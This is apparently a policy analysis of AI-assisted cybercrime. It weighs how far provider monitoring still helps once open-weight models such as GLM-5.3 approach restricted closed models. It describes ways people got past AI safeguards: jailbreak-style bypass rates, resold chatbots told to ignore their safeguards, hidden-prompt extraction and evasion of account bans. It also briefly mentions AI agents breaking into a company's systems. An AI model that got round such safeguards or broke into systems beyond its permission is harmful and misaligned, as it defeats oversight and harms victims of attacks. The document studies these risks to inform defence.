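Monitoring did worse at denying people the capability than at a control's other three jobs. Anthropic's September 2026 report covers criminals Anthropic suspects of belonging to ShinyHunters, a group that steals data and demands payment. In one case they went from first access to mass data theft within hours. Human reviewers cannot prevent a theft that fast unless they have already identified the account, so denial depends mostly on the model or a classifier blocking the request immediately. The report also describes a Russian espionage operation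 that targeted more than 20 organisations and stole over 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency before Anthropic shut the operation down.

Denial may have worked better for the most capable models. Anthropic found no malicious hacking with its Fable or Mythos models, which have stronger safeguards against it. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because Fable had been public for less than three months when the reporting period ended, and Anthropic can count only the misuse it detects.

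Monitoring made misuse more inconvenient by pushing people to disguise their location, steal accounts or start again elsewhere. None of this appears to have seriously hindered the groups in the companies' reports, but those reports select for persistent groups. Amateurs who gave up after one refusal would not appear in them, and monitoring may have deterred those people most.

Monitoring was best at revealing who was misusing the models and how. In September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage campaign that had used Claude against about thirty targets and succeeded against a few. Anthropic attributes the campaign to the Chinese state. The victims might have discovered the break-ins themselves, but they would have had little chance of learning that the same AI system had done much of the work in each one. Monitoring revealed even more about the people behind the Russian and Iranian campaigns.

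Monitoring also produced evidence for later investigations, but the value of that evidence is uncertain. OpenAI and Anthropic both say they shared information with the authorities, but neither reports how many arrests or convictions followed. In the OALABS case, the evidence came from the hacker's own carelessness.

When open-weight models caught up, then, providers stood to lose only a modest ability to deny help to hackers using widely available models. They stood to lose more by no longer being able to learn about the people misusing their models.

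## From restricted Mythos Preview to downloadable GLM-5.3, April to November 2026

Anthropic denied access much more strictly in April 2026, when it judged a new model too good at hacking to sell to the public. It announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April but withheld it from commercial release, according to Chmura's *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (2026). Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected organisations that protect important software. They were to find and fix vulnerabilities, flaws that an attacker could use, before attackers had a comparable model.

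Mythos Preview was unusually good at writing exploits, programs that turn a vulnerability into a working attack. Anthropic reported that engineers with no formal security training asked it to look for serious flaws overnight and had a complete exploit the next morning. Such help would probably matter most to amateurs like the hacker in the OALABS case, who already relied on a weaker model for much of his technical skill.

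Anthropic had an interest in describing its product as powerful, but other evidence supports its claim about exploits. ExploitBench, a public test by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the programs in web pages. According to Anthropic, Mythos Preview used 21 of them to make V8 run any code the attacker chooses, which is the most serious result. Only one other model on the scoreboard did this, for two flaws and with the help of special software.

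The research institute Epoch AI also judged Mythos Preview a big jump in the ability to exploit flaws. Older tests partly hid the jump because leading models already scored near the maximum. Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws may have been smaller, since Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that researchers could already find many of the same bugs without it.

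Anthropic did not expect the restriction to hold for long. In April it warned that other developers, some of them less careful, would soon have similar models. In June it launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Ordinary customers could then use a model this capable, but only under Anthropic's monitoring.

### A lag of four to seven months

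Z.ai released the open-weight GLM-5.2 on 16 June. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) described it as a rival to Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 that cost about half as much to run. Government testers were less impressed, but they found that open models were catching up.

The estimate of a four-to-seven-month capability lag comes from *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July by AISI, a government body that does not sell models. The lag had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

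It used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a weakness in a web application. Eighteen suit someone with a technical job but little knowledge of security, and eight usually need a specialist with at least ten years' experience. With five attempts at each task, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both four months older, at every level of difficulty.

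The other test is a simulated company network of about 20 machines, in which the model must complete a chain of 32 steps that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, finishing about level with Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. AISI gives this result less weight because it has only a few such networks. It also can't tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the skill for the next step or lost track of a long plan.

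The open models were also cheaper. The table gives AISI's cost estimates, based on the developers' advertised prices. The cost per task covers only tasks that both models in a pair solved every time.

| Open model | Cost per task | Closed model of similar ability | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | $6.12 | Opus 4.6 | $15.17 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | $0.28 | Opus 4.5 | $12.50 |

An attacker could therefore make more than 40 attempts with DeepSeek V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5. The saving from GLM-5.2 on the simulated network was smaller, with a run costing about $46 instead of $85.

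Both tests may overstate what the models could do against a real company, because the simulated networks had no defenders trying to stop the attack. They may also understate what the open models can do, because AISI made no special effort to get the best out of them, whereas a determined attacker would.

*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found the model about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6 and clearly worse than Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, contrary to the early press coverage. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which also promotes American industry, but its result agrees with AISI's.

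Later in July the two institutes published a joint test of another Chinese model, Kimi K3 (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Kimi K3 did not achieve the most serious result on any of ExploitBench's 41 flaws. The best closed models, with their safeguards off, achieved it on an average of 20. At that point, open models had caught up with the closed models of the winter but had not matched the jump that Mythos Preview made in April. AISI had warned that its lag estimate could not be used to predict when they would.

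### Z.ai's two-week delay

A few weeks later, on 14 August, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Selected security partners could use the model in the meantime.

Z.ai made GLM-5.3 by giving GLM-5.2 further training, including practice at finding vulnerabilities, rather than building a new model from scratch. Z.ai's own ExploitBench score rose from 24.4 to 54.4 per cent in two months. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes this as a side effect of rewarding the model for discovering flaws. If further training alone can produce such a jump, the lag measured for one open model is a poor guide to the lag for the next.

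The company defended releasing the weights by arguing that advanced defensive tools should be available to small security teams and open-source software developers, not just to the customers of a few closed-model companies, Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters. It also said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks, but people who download the weights get only the refusal training.

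For those two weeks, GLM-5.3 was in effect a closed model. Z.ai could see who used it and could still have cancelled the release if a partner had found something alarming, an advantage over publishing the weights on the first day. But two weeks is a short time for repairs. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) reports that Z.ai had used the model to find 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects, and rated 1,097 of them as medium to high severity. The volunteers who maintain many open-source projects could hardly have fixed hundreds of serious flaws and got the updates to their users before the end of August.

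### How closely GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview

In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026), Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic wrote that models with abilities like those of Mythos Preview "have now arrived". Whether GLM-5.3 was comparable to Mythos Preview depends on the measure.

The two models' results were closest in Anthropic's own exploit tests. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. A difference that small could easily be due to chance. Anthropic sells closed models and benefits if governments regard open ones as dangerous, so it had a reason to emphasise GLM-5.3's strength. But it was also conceding that a cheaper competitor had nearly matched a model it had considered too dangerous to sell.

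CAISI assessed GLM-5.3 in September and called it the most capable open-weight model for hacking. Japan's AI Safety Institute, also a government body, tested it in October. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), a Japanese news report on the test, shows how easily such testing can go wrong. In the first run, GLM-5.3 scored 0.61 out of 16 on ExploitBench, less than its predecessor. Records showed that it had submitted nothing for grading in 32 of the 41 tasks. After the institute corrected how its software passed information to the model, the score rose to 8.34, compared with 5.22 for Claude Opus 4.8.

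At the start of October, the same institute had described the spread of advanced exploit-writing to open models as limited. By the end of the month, it had a downloadable model that beat Opus 4.8. A low score can mean the testers have not yet found the right settings, and people who misuse an open model can keep looking for them as long as they like.

ExploitBench gives points for partial progress, so average scores can also overstate a model's ability. GLM-5.3 got well past the early stages on 31 of the 41 flaws but reached the highest level on only eight, and ran code of its choice on seven. Mythos Preview did that on 21, though Anthropic combined two versions of the test while the Japanese institute allowed one attempt per flaw. An attacker needs a complete exploit, so this gap may matter more than the difference in average scores. But extra attempts are cheap, at about $16.57 per flaw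 by the institute's estimate.

The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on longer simulated attacks. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that the model completed three of 13 attacks at least once and refused none of them. Irregular called this its strongest result for an open-weight model. It had first seen this kind of progress in closed models with GPT-5.2 in December 2025, eight months before GLM-5.3. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) adds that GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading models. Irregular earns money from AI security research, so it benefits when people take such risks seriously, but its finding that the model never completed ten of the attacks suggests that it did not exaggerate the model's abilities.

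Irregular also found a reason to distrust some tests of bug-finding. When it planted flaws in open-source software, GLM-5.3 often noticed them by recalling the original code. Memory contributed to about 80 per cent of the successful runs that Irregular examined. This casts some doubt on Z.ai's headline result, a score of 84.5 per cent on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities. GLM-5.3 beat Anthropic's newer Mythos 5 on that test by less than one point. Closed models recall code too, so memory may not explain the lead, but such a small lead on a test that several models have nearly mastered is weak evidence that GLM-5.3 is better at finding vulnerabilities.

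| Measure and tester | GLM-5.3 | Mythos Preview | Newer closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful exploit attempts, Anthropic | 50 of 410 | 56 of 410 | |
| ExploitBench score, CAISI | about 61% (best of three tries) | 57% | |
| ExploitBench score, Japan's institute | 52% | | |
| ExploitBench score, Z.ai | 54% | | 78% (Mythos 5), 77% (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| Hacking index, Epoch AI | 160 | 165 | 171 (Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra) |

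Epoch AI's index combines many tests, although some models' scores are based on only a few. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) places GLM-5.3 between GPT-5.4, released in March, and GPT-5.5, released in April. The lag in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* seems longer than AISI's estimate, but Epoch AI counted back from October. The time between the release of the closed models and the release of GLM-5.3's weights is about four to six months, which is within AISI's range.

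GLM-5.3 roughly matched Mythos Preview at writing exploits but did somewhat worse on a wider set of hacking tests. By October, it trailed the best closed models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, by 11 points on Epoch AI's index, more than twice the gap between GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview.

The lag in general ability may be shorter. Mozilla, which makes Firefox and favours open models, puts it at about four months in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) puts the best open model 93 days behind on 3 December, and Amazon's model Ergo 177 days behind.

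GLM-5.3 differed most from its closed counterparts in its safeguards. In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques overcame GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time, but never those of the Claude models. Anthropic was judging a competitor against its own product, and the OALABS hacker had got past an older Claude model with little trouble. But CAISI had found a similar weakness in GLM-5.2, which refused most openly malicious requests but none of ten tasks that simply asked it to develop an exploit.

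These percentages hardly matter for a skilled attacker, who can remove the refusals altogether, but they matter more for amateurs, who might have given up if the model had refused.

### What the head start bought

Nearly five months passed between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of GLM-5.3's weights. In that time, according to Fasano and colleagues, Glasswing's members found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

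That figure counts the flaws found, but finding a flaw protects nobody until the software's developers write a fix and users install it. The number of flaws developers had fixed by the end of August would be a much better measure of how much the head start helped.

It is also unclear how many of the 10,000 flaws attackers would otherwise have used. Many vulnerabilities are hard to exploit or are in software that criminals wouldn't bother to attack, and defenders would have found some of the 10,000 anyway with older tools. Z.ai's 2,436 findings also suggest that Glasswing missed many flaws, unless many of those findings were duplicates or false alarms. The head start was probably worth having, because GLM-5.3 can't help anyone exploit a serious flaw on an updated machine if developers fixed it in time, but nobody can yet quantify the harm it prevented.

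### The patch gap

Publishing a fix for an open-source program such as Firefox can put users at risk, because anyone can read the correction as soon as developers make it and see where the flaw was. Users remain exposed until they install the next release, a period known as the patch gap.

Attackers have always been able to study software fixes, but turning one into an exploit used to take a skilled person a lot of work. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, tested whether GLM-5.3 could do it. For six Firefox releases, the model turned fixes that developers had published but not yet shipped into working exploits, for roughly $1,000 each. One exploit let an attacker copy files from the computer of anyone who visited a malicious website.

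Almost any criminal group can afford a thousand dollars. The attacker still has to lure people to the website. The study also covers only one browser, so it does not show that GLM-5.3 could do the same to all software. But Lee used a downloadable model on a real browser, whereas most of the other tests used simulated networks or isolated pieces of software.

The length of exposure depends on a race between the user and the attacker. Counting both times from the day the fix becomes public,

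Days exposed = days until the user installs the update − days until the attacker has an exploit

If the result is negative, the user was never exposed through this route. As an invented example, if an update reaches a user after 20 days and a team of experts needs 30 days to write an exploit, the user is safe. If a model cuts the attacker's time to two days, the user is exposed for 18 days. Delivering the update within five days would reduce that to three.

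This complicates the case for giving defenders a head start. Glasswing's discoveries lead to many more corrections, and each public correction gives people with a model like GLM-5.3 a clue to the flaw. Users who update quickly benefit, but those who update slowly may be worse off than if nobody had found the flaw. Chmura predicted in April that attacks on known but unpatched vulnerabilities would increase. Developers can shorten the time users are exposed by releasing an update when they publish the correction and by installing updates automatically.

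### October's critical flaws

Little seemed to happen in the first month after Z.ai released the weights. According to Blanco, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 by 6 October. A run of critical vulnerabilities followed, which people online called "Black October".

The disclosures included PHP2Shell and one involving GitLab, a platform for hosting software. At the end of the month, the cryptocurrency exchange Binance paused withdrawals after a suspected theft of billions of dollars. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who favours open models, points out in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) that cryptocurrency companies have a long history of such thefts.

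The number of disclosed vulnerabilities can also rise because many defenders are scanning their software with AI, so an increase does not necessarily mean that attackers have better tools. The timing alone does not show that GLM-5.3 is to blame.

Actual attacks are hard to attribute as well. An exploit written with GLM-5.3 may look the same as one from a closed model or a human expert. Nobody keeps logs of a model on a private computer, so investigators would depend on the attacker's carelessness, as they did in the OALABS case. The Japanese institute mentions reports of attackers installing open-weight models on cloud servers they had broken into, but these reports show only that some attackers use such models.

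As in the drug studies, several possible causes arrived together. Stronger closed models were also in use by October, and publicity about AI hacking may have made companies look harder for flaws. A researcher could borrow a method from those studies and compare known vulnerabilities that GLM-5.3 can exploit in tests with those that only stronger models can exploit. If attacks on the first group rose faster after the end of August, GLM-5.3 would be a likely cause. Most of the test results needed for this comparison exist, but data on real attacks are less complete.

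### Disaster, acceleration or a lost battle

Before October's disclosures, Lambert had argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" even if Mythos Preview had leaked in April. He thought a leak would have accelerated an existing rise in attacks without suddenly changing the level of risk. He accused opponents of open models of fear-mongering. He thought their prediction of unprecedented harm was testable, and that the month after GLM-5.3's release suggested it would prove wrong.

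This argument has some force. No disaster had occurred by the time Lambert wrote, though Anthropic had warned in April that the consequences for economies, public safety and national security "could be severe", and the podcast host Rob Wiblin had said that Mythos Preview in criminal hands would be "an actual disaster".

But a quiet month is weak evidence, because attackers conceal what they do and companies often discover a break-in long after it happened. Lambert also took the calm in September as a sign that nobody had needed the head start. Defenders had spent nearly five months searching for flaws with Mythos Preview before GLM-5.3 arrived, and September may have been calm partly because of that work. If so, we can infer little from it about what would have happened if everyone had got the model on the first day.

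On 30 October Lambert returned to the question with less confidence. He still largely stood by the argument, but said he was nervous about it and was not an expert on hacking. He also thought "fine" might be the wrong word for an expensive and turbulent change in how people maintain software. He now distinguished between technology companies having to work much harder and public infrastructure actually failing. October's events were of the first kind, and the people who respond to attacks were under strain but coping.

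Anthropic's position in September was narrower than the warnings Lambert quoted. Fasano and colleagues said that GLM-5.3's weak safeguards significantly increased the abilities available to malicious people, but acknowledged that defenders could benefit too. Lambert could accept both statements. The remaining disagreement is about how much damage results when more people can write exploits, and whether open models help defenders enough to make up for it. The tests of GLM-5.3 can't settle this because they measure the model's capabilities, not how people use them.

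Uren thinks the argument about restricting models has become pointless. In June the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI was making attacks faster and more sophisticated. Uren read this as an admission that governments could no longer keep such abilities from criminals, and called trying to do so "an unwinnable battle". He wanted governments to tighten the security of their own and private systems to prepare for everyone having a Mythos-level model on their desk.

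Within three months, GLM-5.3 showed that he was right about the direction. It has 753 billion parameters, too many to run on an ordinary desktop computer, but a criminal group could rent the hardware.

Restricting access to a strong model for a while may still be worthwhile, even if defenders are bound to lose eventually. In the same newsletter, Uren himself defends police operations against criminal hacking services because the disruption wastes criminals' time and effort, even though some of the services reappeared within three to six months. Delaying criminals' access to a strong model for five months has a similar value, although nobody can withdraw GLM-5.3 the way police can shut down a service again when it returns.

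### Hardening the targets

Uren recommends hardening, which means making computer systems more difficult to attack. This includes fixing flaws, installing updates promptly and limiting what an intruder can reach after breaking in. Its great advantage over monitoring is that it helps whether the attacker uses a closed model, a downloaded one or no AI at all.

Open models can help with this work. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026), originally from WIRED, quotes Guillermo Rauch, who expected GLM-5.3's low cost to be a boon for defenders. His web-hosting company, Vercel, had tried the model as a bug scanner. Hugging Face had used an earlier GLM model to strengthen its systems after OpenAI's agents broke into them in July. Z.ai released a scanning service alongside GLM-5.3. OpenAI and the security firm Trail of Bits have also set up Patch the Planet,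 a programme to help maintainers of open-source software.

Finding flaws is no longer the hardest part, however, because security teams already have more than they can fix and must decide which to deal with first. They rank flaws by technical severity, whether attackers are known to be using them, and the estimated chance that someone soon will. The Japanese institute proposes also considering whether an open-weight model has exploited the flaw in tests. 日本時事新聞 notes that the institute has not yet checked whether this improves the ranking. It also warns against postponing a fix just because no model has exploited the flaw, which is sensible after GLM-5.3's false start at 0.61.

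Hardening and restricted access work better together than either does alone. A five-month delay helps little if nobody repairs anything in the meantime, and repairs help more if developers finish them before a comparable open model appears. As the lag shrinks, defenders have less time to do the same work. This is why AISI describes the lag as a period of preparation.

The burden falls on people who did not cause the problem. Large technology companies can pay for constant scanning and rapid updates, while a small hospital may depend on old equipment that its manufacturer no longer updates. Home routers can go for years without an update because their owners don't know they need one. Cheap exploits endanger these systems most, and neither Glasswing nor GLM-5.3's defensive uses will reach all of them.

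Hardening also protects only against attacks on computers. A company that has installed every update can still lose money when an employee believes an email from someone pretending to be the boss.

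## Which models cybercriminals use, and how many move when they are blocked

Tests of GLM-5.3 measure what an open-weight model can do, but how much such models offset provider monitoring also depends on how many misusers switch to them when blocked. Nobody has tracked a group of banned users to see where they went. Instead, researchers have scanned the internet for open models, tried out criminal chatbots and examined servers that attackers forgot to protect.

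### A survey of 175,000 exposed servers

The largest count comes from SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a joint project of the security company SentinelOne and Censys, which maps computers connected to the internet. Over 293 days, the researchers recorded 7.23 million observations of 175,108 machines in 130 countries that were running Ollama and could be reached by anyone online. By default, Ollama accepts requests only from the computer it runs on, but the owner can open it to the internet by changing one setting.

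An observation is a sighting of a machine, not a user or a request. More than a third of the machines appeared only once, while 13 per cent of all machines produced nearly 76 per cent of the observations. The dependable supply was therefore about 23,000 machines, much smaller than the headline figure.

At least 201 machines, or 0.1 per cent, used standard "uncensored" prompts, which instruct a model to ignore its safeguards. The true number is higher, because the instructions on many servers were not visible. Aaj News' *Open-source AI models vulnerable to criminal misuse, researchers warn*, based on a Reuters report, says the researchers could read the instructions of about a quarter of the models and judged that 7.5 per cent of those could enable harm. That is about 2 per cent of all the models they observed.

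None of these figures is a count of criminals, because the researchers saw how people had set up the servers but not what they used them for. A novelist or a security tester may want an uncensored model, and some owners probably exposed their machines by accident. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of SentinelOne told Reuters that some of the use was "obviously criminal", but the survey doesn't measure how much. It also misses the criminals who matter most here, those who leave Ollama on its default setting, because a scan can't detect them.

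The owner of an exposed machine may also be a victim, because a stranger can send it requests for free, with no provider watching, while the owner pays for the electricity. This would suit someone writing thousands of scam emails. It would be less useful for serious hacking, since the most common models on these machines had between 8 and 14 billion parameters, far fewer than GLM-5.3.

### What underground chatbots run on

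Some offenders buy access to an "uncensored" chatbot instead of running a model themselves. The best known, WormGPT, went on sale on a hacker forum in June 2023. *WormGPT Variants Powered by Grok and Mixtral* (Simonovich, 2025) reports that WormGPT ran on GPT-J, a small open model from 2021, and usually cost €60 to €100 a month. The service closed that August, on the day a journalist identified its creator, but other sellers soon offered similar products, some under the same name.

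Simonovich, a researcher at the security company Cato Networks, got access to two of these later WormGPTs. One, advertised in February 2025, was xAI's closed model Grok with added instructions to ignore its safeguards. The other, advertised in October 2024, ran on Mistral's open-weight model Mixtral.

Simonovich identified both models by getting the chatbots to reveal their hidden instructions and other details. A chatbot's description of itself is weak evidence, because models sometimes get their own names wrong. The evidence for Mixtral is stronger, because the hidden instructions included its name and the chatbot gave technical details that matched its design.

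CyberScoop reports that sellers usually build such tools from open models and other software. But Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 2026) described another exception, a service called Xanthorox. Its seller claimed to have its own model, but the service relied on commercial models whose safeguards the seller had bypassed.

Four services are too few to estimate how many offenders use each kind of model, but they show that someone who pays to escape a provider's safeguards may still be using that provider's model. xAI could cut off every buyer of the Grok version at once by closing the seller's account, although it would see only the seller and could not easily tell the buyers apart. Mistral could not cut off buyers of the Mixtral version if the seller runs it on private hardware.

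### A refusal that hardly delayed a campaign

The closest thing to a documented case of displacement involves propaganda. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement. In mid-October 2025, ChatGPT refused to help this user plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, a Japanese politician who soon became prime minister.

About two weeks later, the user asked ChatGPT to polish a status report on clearly the same campaign. OpenAI then found matching hashtags and memes online, which its models did not appear to have produced. The refusal delayed the campaign by two weeks at most.

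What replaced ChatGPT is less clear. The user claimed that colleagues had experimented with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, two Chinese open-weight models, but OpenAI could not confirm this. The user also claimed that 300 people in one province worked on such campaigns, and they could have written the plan without AI. If they did, the open models did not make up for the loss of ChatGPT, because its help had never been necessary.

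The campaign achieved very little. None of the videos OpenAI found had more than four views when investigators checked, and social media companies reportedly removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days. Those removals probably did more to limit the campaign than ChatGPT's refusal, and they would have worked just as well against posts written with an open model.

OpenAI learned of all this only because the user came back with the status report instead of taking it to DeepSeek.

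Other offenders use closed and open models for different parts of the same job. Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) reports that the people behind a group of Chinese-language accounts used ChatGPT to improve phishing software that they wanted to run on DeepSeek. OpenAI could catch them while they were working on the software, but they would no longer need ChatGPT once the software worked.

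### Attacks that used open models since August 2026

Bloomberg's *China’s Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (25 August 2026) reported that, according to the Taiwanese security firm TeamT5, Chinese state-affiliated groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI for routine work and for developing malicious software. TeamT5 said DeepSeek's models were popular with these groups because they perform well and are easy to customise. But the researchers could not always identify which model a group had used, and the groups might have increased their attacks without AI.

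Google reported the best-documented case in November. Its analysts found an unprotected server belonging to Russian-speaking hackers, who had built a system that Google calls exploit_agent. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) explains that the system watches for patches to widely used software, infers the flaw each patch fixes, writes an exploit and launches it. Data on the server pointed to French media, entertainment and education websites as targets. The system exploits the same patch gap that Lee tested with Firefox, but it attacks real victims and runs without a human operator.

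Exploit_agent used both closed models and models running on the hackers' own hardware. These local models were almost certainly open-weight, unless the hackers had stolen or trained their own. Markovic (2026) reports in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* that Google learned of both kinds of model because the hackers had left the server exposed, including a configuration file with a place for the access keys to hosted models. Neither account names the local models or identifies the model that wrote the exploits that worked. If the local models did only routine work, the closed models' providers could still have stopped the attacks by banning the hackers.

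The FBI warned in the same month that attackers had been using ARTEX, an open-source program for automated security testing, since at least August. Such programs direct a language model, so finding ARTEX on a victim's network does not reveal which model the attacker used.

Investigators can sometimes tell that an AI helped write an exploit, but not which model it was. In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group described criminals who planned to use a previously unknown flaw to get past two-factor authentication. Their exploit contained textbook explanations and an invented severity score, which convinced Google that an AI had helped write it. Google did not think the AI was its own model, Gemini, but could not identify which model it was.

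Malicious software sometimes reveals which models its operators use. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that PROMPTSTEAL, which the Russia-linked group APT28 used, sent requests to open models on the website Hugging Face. Although the models were open, someone else hosted them and could in principle have blocked the requests. An offender who moves to an open model must therefore run it privately to escape monitoring completely.

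Google also counted 22 zero-days, flaws unknown to the software's maker, that attackers exploited in August. The monthly average was 11 earlier in 2026 and eight in 2025. GLM-5.3's weights did not become public until the end of August, so the increase must have had other causes, perhaps including older open models.

### Why some offenders stay with monitored services

Google's May report describes a small industry for getting around bans on closed models. Some software registers new accounts automatically and passes the checks meant to stop this. Other software combines many accounts with different companies, so the work can continue if one company closes an account. The users include state-backed hackers, some of whom want the most expensive versions of the models.

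They would hardly go to this trouble if a downloaded model worked as well for them. For difficult work, access to a model a few months ahead of the downloadable ones may be worth the trouble. But Google can see misuse of Gemini more easily than misuse of a privately run model, so its reports probably overstate how many offenders stay.

Hardware is another obstacle. In the SentinelLABS survey, 72 per cent of the compressed formats used about four bits, or half a byte, for each parameter. At that size, the weights alone need

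14 billion parameters × 0.5 bytes = 7 gigabytes

753 billion parameters × 0.5 bytes ≈ 377 gigabytes

The first model fits on a good gaming computer. The second, which is the size of GLM-5.3, needs several specialised chips. An offender can rent the chips, but then has to find and pay another company and maintain the system, whereas a closed model works as soon as the user logs in.

Criminals who break into a cloud account can use a hosted model, or the hardware to run an open one, without paying for it. SecurityBrief, a technology news site, describes an intruder who broke into a victim's account, switched on its AI services and requested more graphics chips.

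Many offenders also seem to think that nobody is watching. OpenAI's February report describes workers at a romance scam in Cambodia who used ChatGPT for tax advice and gave their occupation as "scammer". The Chinese user seems to have been similarly unconcerned, bringing a secret campaign back to the company whose model had just refused to plan it.

These reasons could weaken quickly. Cheaper hardware would remove one of them, and a well-publicised arrest based on ChatGPT records might remove another. If providers' strict identity checks make a blocked account too expensive to replace, some offenders will give up, but others will make the effort to run an open model.

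### What a fall in detected misuse can mean

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a provider catches 1,000 fraudsters one year and 600 the next. It would publish the same figure of 600 whether the other 400 gave up, moved to an open model, or stayed and learned to hide behind pooled accounts, but the effect on fraud would differ. If they gave up, there are 400 fewer fraudsters. If they moved to an open model that works 80 per cent as well for them, fraud falls only as much as if 80 of them had given up. If they stayed and hid, fraud has not fallen.

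Drug researchers avoided this problem by using records that did not come from the suppliers subject to the controls, such as hospital admissions. Police could collect similar records for AI by noting which models they find on computers seized from hackers and fraudsters. The sample would include too many careless people, like the OALABS hacker, but that bias would probably change slowly, so if private copies of open models became much more common just after a large wave of bans, displacement would be a likely explanation.

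### What Operation Endgame cost criminals

Police operations partly make up for the missing data, because investigators can see when a criminal service disappears and when it returns. Operation Endgame, a series of international police actions that began in 2024, targets services that supply other criminals with malicious software and access to infected computers. Uren notes that some of these services were back within three to six months.

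Police disruptions did not close the services permanently, but they forced customers to find new tools, adapt their methods and decide whether to trust a revived service that the police might be watching. If the police disrupted a service once a year and it took three to six months to return each time, it would be unavailable for a quarter to half of the year.

A ban from an AI provider causes some of the same disruption. The banned person may have to rewrite software and instructions that worked with the old model, and test whether the new one is good enough. This is probably less disruptive than losing a criminal supplier, because programs that connect to several models make switching easier. The person also has to do most of this work only once, whereas the police can disrupt a criminal supplier repeatedly.

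Distrust could work better against sellers of underground chatbots, because their customers cannot easily tell whether a chatbot runs on a private server or forwards every request to a company like xAI. The original WormGPT closed within a day of its creator being exposed, which suggests that these sellers are vulnerable to publicity, although the trade continued.

### How much misuse monitoring might still prevent

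With so little data, a worked example can at least show which missing numbers matter most. All the figures here are invented. Suppose there are 1,000 misusers who would each do the same amount of harm:

- 400 never touch a monitored service, which leaves 600.
- Providers catch 30 per cent of the 600, or 180 people.
- Half of those caught, 90 people, give up.
- The other 90 move to an open model that serves them 80 per cent as well, so their misuse falls by the equivalent of 18 people.

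Monitoring then prevents as much misuse as if 108 of the 1,000 had given up. As a formula,

0.6 × 0.3 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.108, or 10.8 per cent

The offset here is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. If there were no open models and everyone caught gave up, monitoring would prevent 18 per cent. The table sets each number in turn to its lowest and highest possible values and keeps the other three fixed.

| Number changed | Starting value | Misuse prevented if it were 0% | Misuse prevented if it were 100% |
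|---|---|---|---|
| Misusers who never touch a monitored service | 40% | 18% | 0% |
| Share of the rest whom providers catch | 30% | 0% | 36% |
| Share of those caught who move | 50% | 18% | 3.6% |
| How well the open model serves them | 80% | 18% | 9% |

The effect of monitoring depends most on the share of cybercriminals that providers catch. The effect ranges from nothing if they catch none to 36 per cent if they catch all, and doubling the share from 30 to 60 per cent would double the effect from 10.8 to 21.6 per cent. The quality of the open model matters less. If half of those caught still give up, even a perfect substitute would reduce the effect only from 10.8 to 9 per cent.

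However, a better open model would probably change the other numbers too. If 60 per cent of misusers never used a monitored service, providers caught 30 per cent of the rest, and 80 per cent of those caught moved to an open model as good as the closed one, monitoring would prevent only 2.4 per cent of misuse. Better detection would then help much less, since catching 60 per cent instead of 30 would raise the figure to only 4.8 per cent.

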